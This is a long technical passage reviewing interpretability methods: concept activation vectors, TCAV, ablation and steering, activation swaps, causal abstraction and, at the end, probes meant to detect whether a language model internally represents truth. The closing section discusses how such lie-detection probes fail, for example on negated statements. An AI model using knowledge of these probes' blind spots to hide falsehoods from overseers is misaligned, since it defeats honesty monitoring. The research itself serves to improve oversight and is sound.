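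Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They used accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture itself. The networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, however often the captions were wrong, but their reliance on it for cucumbers depended on how reliable the captions were. The TCAV scores followed both patterns. When 50 people looked at heat maps of important pixels, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

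This is good evidence that TCAV can work, but the conditions were favourable. A printed word and a photographed cab look nothing alike, and the experimenters shuffled the other pixels in the examples for the caption CAV so that the CAV couldn't pick up the objects. Most concepts are harder to isolate. If a CAV is the sum of a stripes direction *s* and a grassland direction *g*, then *S* = ∇*h* · *s* + ∇*h* · *g*. If the zebra score rises with grassland and doesn't depend on stripes, *S* is still positive, and the user wrongly attributes the effect to stripes. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that probes have the same problem. The significance test doesn't detect it, because a CAV that contains grassland in every training run gives consistent scores.

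### Vectors trained without the concept

Researchers usually judge a concept activation vector (CAV) by how accurately it classifies new examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether that accuracy shows that a CAV captures its concept by training CAVs without any examples of the concept.

They used ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. For each kind, they trained an ordinary CAV on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They ran this classifier on more pictures without the object until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing it. They then trained a second CAV to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives, and tested both CAVs on 100 pictures with the object and 100 without.

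The ordinary CAVs had an average accuracy of 81 percent, and the CAVs trained on false positives had an average of 74 percent. The mean cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same object was 0.62, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and ordinary CAVs score 31 percentage points above that. Features that occur in pictures without the object are enough to gain 24 of those points. Accuracy in this range therefore can't establish that a CAV stands for its label, although the ordinary CAVs may not have gained most of their own points from the same features.

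The similarity of 0.62 suggests that they did use many of them, but the procedure produces some of that similarity. The first classifier selected the false positives, so all of them lie on its positive side, and the two CAVs also share their negative examples. The examples for the sink and toilet CAVs were not selected this way.

False positives can also come from features of the object itself. Those for "building" seemed to have sky in common, and those for "car" seemed to have roads and buildings in common, which are background. Those for "dog", however, seemed to share features of living animals. Fur and four legs are part of what a dog looks like, so a CAV that relies on them is too broad, which is a different fault from responding to the lawn behind the dog.

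In the same paper, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also calculated TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 of ResNet50's categories, with more encouraging results. The scores were about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other categories. This suggests that the CAV represents more than the places where people photograph dogs.

They tested the role of the background more directly by replacing it in the test pictures with random scenes that didn't contain the object. The accuracy of ordinary CAVs fell from 83 percent to 55 percent, barely better than guessing. ResNet50 may process these edited pictures badly, which would account for some of the fall. Even so, a user who had seen only the 83 percent figure would have had no warning of the drop.

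### Entangled concepts

Researchers rarely know which concepts a network needs to recognise a category in real photographs. Nicolson and colleagues avoided this problem by using Elements, a dataset of synthetic pictures that each contain four objects with a chosen colour, shape and texture. The network's categories are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles". They trained one network on pictures in which every combination was equally likely, and a second on pictures in which only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be blue or green.

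For "striped triangles", the first network had high TCAV scores across several layers only for stripes and triangles, as it should. The second also had high scores for red. It made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that it used colour. They attribute the high red scores to the red CAV, which had become similar to the triangle CAV. Their evidence shows that the network didn't need red to classify these pictures correctly, but red could still have slightly raised the network's own score for striped triangles without causing a mistake.

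A third network was trained on pictures in which red and triangles always occurred together. Its CAVs for red and triangles were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for one concept. Even in the first network, the CAV for red had a negative similarity to those for blue and green, so it also stood for "not blue" and "not green", much as the French direction might stand for "not English".

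### The negative examples define the concept too

The influence of the negative examples is easiest to see in a simpler kind of CAV, which needs no classifier:

*v* = mean activation of the positives − mean activation of the negatives

This formula weights both sets of examples equally. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, showed that one common kind of classifier gives nearly the same direction when the penalty on large weights is strong. They warn that a concept activation vector (CAV) can depend strongly on the negative examples, which users choose rather arbitrarily.

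Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin and built CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. These CAVs were only 50 to 65 percent accurate with random photographs as negatives. Using photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature altogether raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 percent.

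However, this also changed what the CAVs meant. Concepts with opposite meanings often became each other's closest match. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 to the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity to every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the shared set of negatives had caused it.

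The CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" vascular structures can be similar when both are computed by subtracting the mean activation for "absent". Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks whether vascular structures are visible, and the second whether they are regular. If the mean activations are (0, 0) for "absent", (3, 1) for "regular" and (3, −1) for "irregular", subtracting "absent" leaves (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Both CAVs mostly represent the presence of vascular structures, and only a small part of each represents their regularity, which is the difference that matters to a dermatologist.

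Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, because the first set was too inaccurate and the second didn't seem to stand for its labels. The scores still looked convincing, partly because those for many of the medical concepts agreed across layers. A user who checked only whether the scores made medical sense would have accepted them, because irregular and atypical features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

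Kim and colleagues had already partly solved this problem with relative CAVs, which separate one concept from related ones. In the calculation above, subtracting "irregular" from "regular" gives (0, 2), which tracks regularity alone. *ConEx* (2026) also takes its negative examples from pictures of other concepts. This kind of CAV represents a contrast, such as stripes versus dots, and the user has to report it as one.

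### Position and layer

Many image networks keep a rough map of the picture in their activations, with a separate group of entries for each position. If all the striped objects in the examples are on the left, most of the CAV's weight can be on the left of the map. Nicolson and colleagues show this by calculating the length of the part of the CAV at each position.

For one network's category "striped triangles on the left", a CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while one for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors, so the network's response to stripes depended on where they were. If a user had unknowingly collected only examples with stripes on the right, the result would have suggested that stripes don't matter. In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders had most of its weight along the top edge. Flipping the example pictures at random made the CAV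 more accurate, but its weights remained lopsided.

A CAV also belongs to one layer, and CAVs for the same concept in two layers usually have different effects on the network. This is partly because networks often replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Adding 1 to an entry of 2 then raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an entry of −3 changes nothing. No single vector in the later layer can reproduce both effects. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two CAVs can have the same effect for every input only if the computation between their layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly each time the first CAV is added. This condition is unlikely to hold in practice.

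TCAV scores can consequently contradict each other. In one Elements network, the classifiers for shapes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer tested, but the scores for "cross" suggested a positive influence on a category at one layer and a negative influence at the next. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

agreement = |2 × (share of layers with a score above that of random vectors − 0.5)|

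If six layers out of eight are above, the agreement is 0.5, and if four are, it is 0. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet50 trained on photographs. Agreement was 0 in 5.5 and 2.1 percent of cases, respectively, and 0.5 or lower in 23 and 14 percent. A result from a single layer is therefore usually representative, but the risk that it isn't is too large to ignore. In the melanoma network, "ruler" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another. The classifiers at those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either layer.

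### How much the remedies help

Testing several layers and comparing CAVs with each other can reveal a problem with a CAV, but they don't fix it. To compare CAVs, the user writes down which concepts should be similar and which should be opposed, then checks the cosine similarities. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) did a related check on language model activations. In GPT-OSS-20B, the distance between sentences about computer science and sentences from Shakespeare was about 1.4 times the distance between sentences within each group. For hateful and non-hateful tweets, the ratio was 1.01. A single direction might still separate the tweets, but a CAV for hate speech built from such activations would be suspect.

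Other remedies change how the user trains the CAV. A translation-invariant CAV gives each kind of entry the same weight at every position, so it cannot rely on where something appears. A segmentation CAV uses outlines of the object to learn which positions in the picture should score high. A mixed CAV averages a segmentation CAV with an ordinary one. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared these on accuracy, hard accuracy (accuracy after the backgrounds have changed) and segmentation score (the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline).

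| Type of CAV | Accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9 | 55.1 | 0.161 |
| Ordinary, translation-invariant | 84.8 | 57.1 | 0.186 |
| Mean difference | 80.4 | 53.5 | 0.143 |
| Mean difference, translation-invariant | 82.3 | 53.9 | 0.155 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 | 0.231 |
| Segmentation, translation-invariant | 72.8 | 60.7 | 0.225 |
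| Mixed, translation-invariant | 84.8 | 58.6 | 0.205 |

Translation invariance is an easy choice for image networks because it improves an ordinary CAV on all three measures and needs no extra data. Segmentation gives the best hard accuracy but greatly lowers ordinary accuracy, and it requires outlines, which don't exist for a concept such as "blurred". The mixed CAV keeps most of the benefit of both. All the gains are modest, though. With the usual background gone, even the best hard accuracy is 60.7 percent, about ten points better than guessing.

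The mean-difference CAV does worse than the ordinary one here, which is surprising because other researchers recommend it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that a classifier learns whichever direction best separates the examples, so noise tilts it away from the concept's own direction. In one of their examples, the concept's direction is (1, 1) and the network's output is *a*₁ − *a*₂. Moving along (1, 1) leaves the output unchanged, so the output doesn't depend on the concept. But if noise tilts the CAV to, say, (1, 0.5), the derivative along it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for every input, and the TCAV score is 1, the maximum.

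Pahde and colleagues tested this on synthetic birds in ten categories. Each category was defined by one body part while the other parts varied at random, so a network had to use that part to classify the bird. For two of three networks, the mean-difference CAVs gave the strongest possible TCAV result and classifier CAVs fell short. For the third, all types did equally well. The mean-difference CAVs also aligned better with the true concept direction on three sets of pictures. However, they defined the true direction as the change in activation when they added the concept to a picture, which favors a method that averages differences in activations.

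They also added a timestamp to some melanoma pictures so that networks would learn to rely on it, then retrained the networks to be insensitive to the timestamp's CAV. When every test picture had a timestamp, one network's accuracy rose from 54 percent to 73 percent with a mean-difference CAV, and to at most 60 percent with a classifier CAV. With the mean-difference CAV, its accuracy on pictures without the timestamp fell from 84 to 76 percent, a larger loss than with the classifier CAVs. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) also uses mean differences, because they make TCAV scores more consistent and less sensitive to noise in the examples.

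The two sets of results are consistent because averaging cancels noise that varies independently of the concept, such as the other body parts of the synthetic birds, but keeps anything that accompanies the concept. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, grass stays in the average, and the one horse on a beach barely changes it. A classifier can learn more from that one picture. In the experiments of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, classifier CAVs kept improving as the number of examples grew, while mean-difference CAVs were accurate with few examples and then stopped improving. The mean difference therefore suits a user with few examples and noisy activations, while a classifier is better with many varied examples. Neither method can separate horses from grass if every horse in the examples stands on grass and no negative example shows any. The user then needs pictures of horses on beaches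 and of empty pastures.

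## Testing whether the model uses what was decoded

Better example pictures can improve a concept activation vector, but they can't show whether the network's later layers use the information the vector picks out. TCAV comes closer to showing this because it calculates how the output would respond to a tiny step along the vector. A more direct test is to change the activation substantially, run the later layers, and see how the output changes.

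### Removing, adding and swapping

Let *v* be a direction of length 1 and *h* an activation, so that *h* · *v* is the activation's score on that direction. To remove the direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

If the probe's direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and an input's activation is *h* = (3, 1), the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The researcher subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) from *h*, which leaves (1.44, −1.08), an activation with a score of zero. Once the researcher has done this for every input, all the scores are zero, and a probe that reads only this direction can no longer tell the inputs apart.

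Adding a direction, also called steering, means computing *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the activation becomes (4.2, 2.6) and its score rises to 4.6.

In a swap, the researcher runs the model on a second input and copies all or part of an activation from that run into the run on the first input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", storing one component's activation, and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for recalling where landmarks are. The researcher can also swap only the score on one direction. If the second input's activation is (1, −2), its score is −1, and the first activation becomes (3, 1) + (−1 − 2.6) × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, −1.88). This changes the first activation's score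 from 2.6 to −1 and leaves the rest of it unchanged.

Removal tests whether the model needs the information, and steering tests whether the direction can change the output at all. A swap uses a score that the network produces, while removal sets the score to zero, which the network may not produce. If French sentences score around 6 and English ones around 2, zero is typical of neither language, and that alone may make the output worse.

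### Readable information that makes no difference

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties that probes find in BERT's activations to test whether the model needs them. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. They trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until no linear probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT's output layer predict words from the altered activations. Before the removal, its accuracy was 94 percent, which is high because in this experiment BERT could see the words it was predicting.

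| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
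| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information from BERT's final activations didn't hurt its predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, which this experiment would miss. When they hid the words and made BERT guess them, removing the two kinds of phrase boundary lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, so the information may matter slightly for guessing hidden words.

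The results for grammatical relations are less informative than they look, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves almost nothing, whichever directions they are. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97 percent for the 12 parts of speech but only 74 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too. The evidence that BERT uses a property is strongest for the 12 parts of speech, because removing random directions instead does little harm and restoring the labels repairs the damage.

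Researchers have found a similar gap in image networks. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that linear probes rate units that respond very selectively to one category as the most important, but removing these units reduces performance only slightly, and sometimes not at all. In four networks, including AlexNet and ResNet101, the units that probes picked out overlapped only weakly with those whose removal reduced performance. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity predicted the loss in performance better than selectivity alone.

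### Why removal can damage the wrong thing

Amnesic probing relies on probes to locate the property it removes. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use other information even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy.

Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks profession, positive for doctors and negative for nurses, and the second tracks gender, positive for men and negative for women. Male doctors are at (1, 1), female nurses at (−1, −1), male nurses at (−1, 3) and female doctors at (1, −3). A probe that uses only the second entry identifies gender perfectly, with a gap of 1 between its boundary and the nearest examples, the male doctors and female nurses. A probe along (1, 1)/√2 also gets every case right and leaves a gap of 1.41. Standard training, if it runs long enough, finds the probe with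 the widest gap, so the fitted "gender" probe also uses profession.

Removing that probe's direction turns an activation (*p*, *g*) into ((*p* − *g*)/2, (*g* − *p*)/2). A male doctor at (1, 3) moves to (−1, 1). A classifier that uses only the first entry was unaffected by gender before the removal, but it now classifies this doctor as a nurse because of his gender. The removal damaged the information about profession and mixed gender into what remains.

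Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, by giving it the same value in every training example. Removing the concept should have left these classifiers unchanged. One classifier detected number words in artificial sentences, and the concept to remove was sentence length. Its accuracy eventually fell to chance (50 percent) at every level of correlation they tried between number words and sentence length. If they stopped the removal as soon as accuracy began to drop, the classifier could end up relying on sentence length more than before. Accuracy also fell to chance for a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences when they removed the presence of words such as "never", unless those words were uncorrelated with contradiction. Training a network to defeat a gender or race probe on tweets also did not significantly reduce its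 reliance on gender or race.

Anyone running an amnesic experiment on any of these classifiers would have wrongly concluded that it used the concept. Random directions are a poor control for this error, because removing them rarely removes the information correlated with the concept. The problem mainly affects positive findings, such as BERT's use of parts of speech. It gives no reason to doubt that BERT's output layer did not use phrase boundaries, since removing too much information would have increased the damage. However, the method removes only what linear probes can read, which weakens that finding.

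### Other ways to measure use

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, retrained the chess program Stockfish several times instead of removing anything from activations. Each time, they left out all training positions that showed a certain concept, such as only one player having both bishops. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the normal one.

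Without examples of a queen advantage, the program lost 31.6 Elo points, a measure of chess strength. It lost 21.7 points without examples of the bishop pair and 10.0 without examples of the knight pair, although probes on the normal program detected these two concepts almost equally well. Without positions that had exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept chosen to be useless, it lost 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

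Probe accuracy was a better guide here than in BERT, with a correlation of about 0.7 with the loss in strength. The drop in a neural-network probe's accuracy after retraining had a higher correlation, 0.92. With only six concepts, neither figure is precise. Retraining also measures how much a program gains from learning about a concept, which is different from whether a trained program uses it, and removing a concept from the training data may remove related concepts too.

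Another approach is to trace what produces a probe's score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced some of a language model's components with close approximations built from features that are each active on few inputs. For a given prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and, separately, which contributed to the model's choice of next token. For example, a prompt might quote an abusive message in a harassment report, so that the model processes toxic text but continues with a harmless word such as "removed".

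In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe's score lowered that score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and lowered the score by just 0.7. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the features that contributed only to the truthfulness probe's score lowered it from 41.9 to 29.8, but also changed the next token in a quarter of cases. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing such features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

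Some of this separation comes from the method, because Palit and colleagues chose each group of features for contributing to one result and not the other. The experiment still shows that much of a probe's score can come from computation that the next token doesn't depend on. But the toxicity features might still affect words later in the answer. Other features contributed to both results, and removing them lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed 38 percent of the tokens.

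### A swap that worked

In a well-known successful test published in 2025, Anthropic researchers asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and they found features inside it that seemed to stand for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

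This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy. Damaging a network can make it fail in many ways, but few kinds of damage would make it name the capital of the state the researchers chose. The result supports the claim that the model first works out the state and then uses it to find the capital. It doesn't fully settle what the features stand for, since features that meant "the place whose capital is Austin" would pass the same test. Swapping the features in other questions about Texas, such as which states border it, would help distinguish that meaning from "Texas".

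### When a swap creates the effect it finds

Makelov and colleagues show that even a swap with exactly the predicted effect can be misleading. In their simplest example, a network copies its input *x* to its output. It has three internal entries, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first entry cannot affect the output, and the second could but is always zero.

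Swapping the score on the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the internal entries from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. In normal operation the output depends only on the third entry, which the swap didn't touch, so this result could mislead a researcher into concluding that the network carries *x* along this direction. The score varies with the input because of the first entry, which doesn't affect the output. The swap changes the output only because it also activates the second entry, which is normally inactive.

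Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", for example, the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses the order of the names, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. They searched for directions that would make the model behave as if the names were in the opposite order.

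| What they swapped | Preference for the right name removed (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| A direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

A value above 100 in the middle column means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the next step of the computation multiplies by zero. When this part was removed, the direction in the MLP lost most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. The swap in the MLP also pushed the layer's output outside its normal range.

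Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good directions also fail this test. In the copying network, the third entry is the obvious place to find *x*. But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, because changes in the second and third entries can cancel in the output. Without that part, the same swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also argue that, in a model that gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right, changing 4.2 percent of answers amounts to finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued against judging by changed answers, because several components often contribute to the same task, and three components with an effect this large would reliably change the answer.

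The objection to the test is correct. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction in their small network is artificial, since describing the same three entries in rotated coordinates reverses the roles. The comparison with the whole MLP activation is harder to object to. Swapping the entire activation also swaps the direction they found, yet it didn't move the model towards the wrong name. Either the MLP doesn't normally pass on the order of the names, or it contains two signals about the order that cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely. Swapping the whole component as well as the direction is therefore a useful check, and it doesn't depend on the disputed test.

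Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, give further evidence that an edit can succeed without resembling the model's own activations. They gave models an ethical dilemma, with or without a suggestion that its author was in the wrong, and trained a small network to edit the activations from one version so that they would have the effect of the other. In a DeepSeek reasoning model, edits trained to reproduce the output recovered 47.8 percent of the difference the suggestion made. Edits trained to reproduce the activations matched the real ones more closely but recovered only 20.4 percent. Im and colleagues therefore used their edits to form hypotheses, which they tested by swapping in real activations from the other prompt.

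### Several directions, one effect

Steering has a similar weakness. If the later layers compute their output from the first entry alone, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 3) have the same effect, although the vectors point in very different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in two language models, for five traits. Many different vectors shifted the models' behaviour in the same way, even on varied prompts. The vectors worked reliably, but we can't tell from this which, if any, represented the trait.

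Adding a vector can also steer a model to the right answer when a common decoding method fails to find that answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) adds vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, and also tries to read the answers with the logit lens. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens could not read the answer, while in 3 the logit lens could read the answer but steering failed. For capitals in one Llama model, steering produced the right answer 88 percent of the time, but the logit lens had it among its top ten words less than 6 percent of the time. Another decoding method might have found the answers.

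Correlated concepts add to the uncertainty because an intervention on a direction changes everything the direction contains. Suppose the researcher with the French direction takes 200 English sentences and sets each one's score to the average for French sentences. The model then continues 170 of them in French. When the researcher instead moves the activations equally far in random directions, the model continues two of them in French.

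The later layers respond to something in this direction, and they don't use it only for spelling. If they did, the model would have kept writing English, perhaps with more accents on words like "café". But the direction may be a sum of French and accented letters, with only the French part causing the switch to French. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the direction represents "not English", because French may be the language this model is most likely to write when English becomes unlikely.

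### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also use swaps to test a hypothesis about a whole computation, a method called causal abstraction. For example, a network might take two pairs of shapes and classify whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks each pair for a match, then compares the two results.

For the input square, square, circle, triangle, the algorithm answers no because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. If we replace the first pair's result with "different", taken from another input, the answer becomes yes because both pairs now count as different. A researcher who thinks part of the network's activation holds the first pair's result can replace that part with its value from the other input and check whether the network also switches to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy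 is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between matching interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each step of the algorithm is. Researchers also need an alignment, which assigns a separate part of the network to each step. Single entries of an activation rarely correspond to steps, so researchers usually train a reversible function that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for "the first pair matches". They swap those numbers and convert the list back. Most studies allow only linear functions, such as rotations.

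Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without that limit, some reversible function will align any network with any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps them distinct and can lead to every output, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task. If every input produces its own activation, a flexible enough function can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

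They then trained such functions. On the four-shape task, with linear functions, the results for the pairs had seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear functions, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 percent even in a network with random weights. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, non-linear functions reached 100 percent in language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. For one algorithm on the four-shape task, which copies the first shape, accuracy stayed near 50 percent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their functions.

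The results for linear functions were more reassuring. In a model with 410 million parameters, the functions' accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Intuitively this favours linear functions, but they sometimes did better than the model itself, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the intuition formally. They recommend linear functions when there is reason to think the model encodes the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a function's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has found a principled way to do so.

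Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are still willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some function aligns with it, because the function lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on inputs that were not used to find the alignment. If a child solves the four-shape task by the algorithm above, we can expect the child to solve it with arrows pointing up or down too. An alignment that works only for the shapes in the experiment does not support that kind of prediction.

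Sutter and colleagues' own data support this reply. When they trained a non-linear function on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The 100 percent result came from tests that reused names from training.

Requiring linear functions would also exclude most of the contrived alignments, but it could exclude real ones too. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, which store the sequence in a form that no linear function can separate. They know of no such case in a large language model trained on ordinary text. Testing on new kinds of input doesn't require deciding which functions to allow. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how much of the accuracy the function can produce alone.

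## A worked case: what probes for truth pick out

Researchers have applied nearly all of these tests to the claim that language models internally represent whether a statement is true. The claim matters in practice because models sometimes output falsehoods. If some internal state tracks truth, a user could compare it with the output and notice when the two disagree.

To train a probe for truth, researchers need statements they can label with confidence, so they mostly choose simple, settled facts. In these statements, truth nearly always coincides with other properties.

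| Statement and setting | True | Widely believed | Likely wording | Speaker agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher writes "Paris is in France" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A teacher gives "Paris is in Japan" as an example of a mistake | no | no | no | no |
| A pet owner writes "Goldfish forget everything within seconds" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A teacher gives "Paris is not in France" as an example of a mistake | no | no | yes | no |
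| A flat-earther quotes "The Earth is round" in order to deny it | yes | yes | yes | no |

A probe trained only on cases like the first two could pick out any of the four properties. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists further candidates, such as "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by person X". Better data can rule out some of them, but ruling out the rest often requires statements that nobody can label with certainty. Mistaken labels can also make a probe for common belief score higher than a probe for truth. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann used a dataset that includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true.

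### Probes trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell argued in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) that information about whether a sentence is true is useful even to a model whose only task is to predict the next word. For example, the text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to describe this as a misconception, while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about other planets.

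"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes a small neural network trained to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. The dataset had 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true, and the classifier was trained on five topics at a time and tested on the sixth. On OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, accuracy averaged 71 percent at the best layer, ranging from 61 percent for animals to 81 percent for companies and cities. On a Llama 2 model, the average reached 83 percent. The same classifier got 54 percent from BERT's activations, and showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it directly did no better than that.

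These results show that the activations contain something related to truth that carries over to new topics. But Azaria and Mitchell made most of the false statements by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Such combinations of words are rare, so a probe could do well by detecting unlikely text.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this explanation on Llama 2 models. They used template statements about city locations, Spanish word meanings and number sizes, and added versions with "not". For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the largest model assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

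Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts. These probes were good at telling true from false statements about the Spanish words, where truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than guessing on some statements where likely text tends to be false. In the two larger models, probes trained on true and false number comparisons were more than 95 percent accurate on the Spanish words. The truth probes were therefore detecting more than likely wording. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because all their statements are uncontroversial.

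### What happens when a statement contains "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had already found a serious failure in the earlier probes. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and it was 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from its training data. When they negated some of those facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent. A probe unaffected by "not" would have scored about 18 percent, so "not" had some effect, but much less than it should. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53 and 60 percent.

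Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by showing that truth occupies two directions instead of one. On the first, which we can call *g*, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". On the second, *s*, the order reverses when "not" appears. Apart from a constant, the activation for a statement is roughly

*τg* + *τps*

where *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one.

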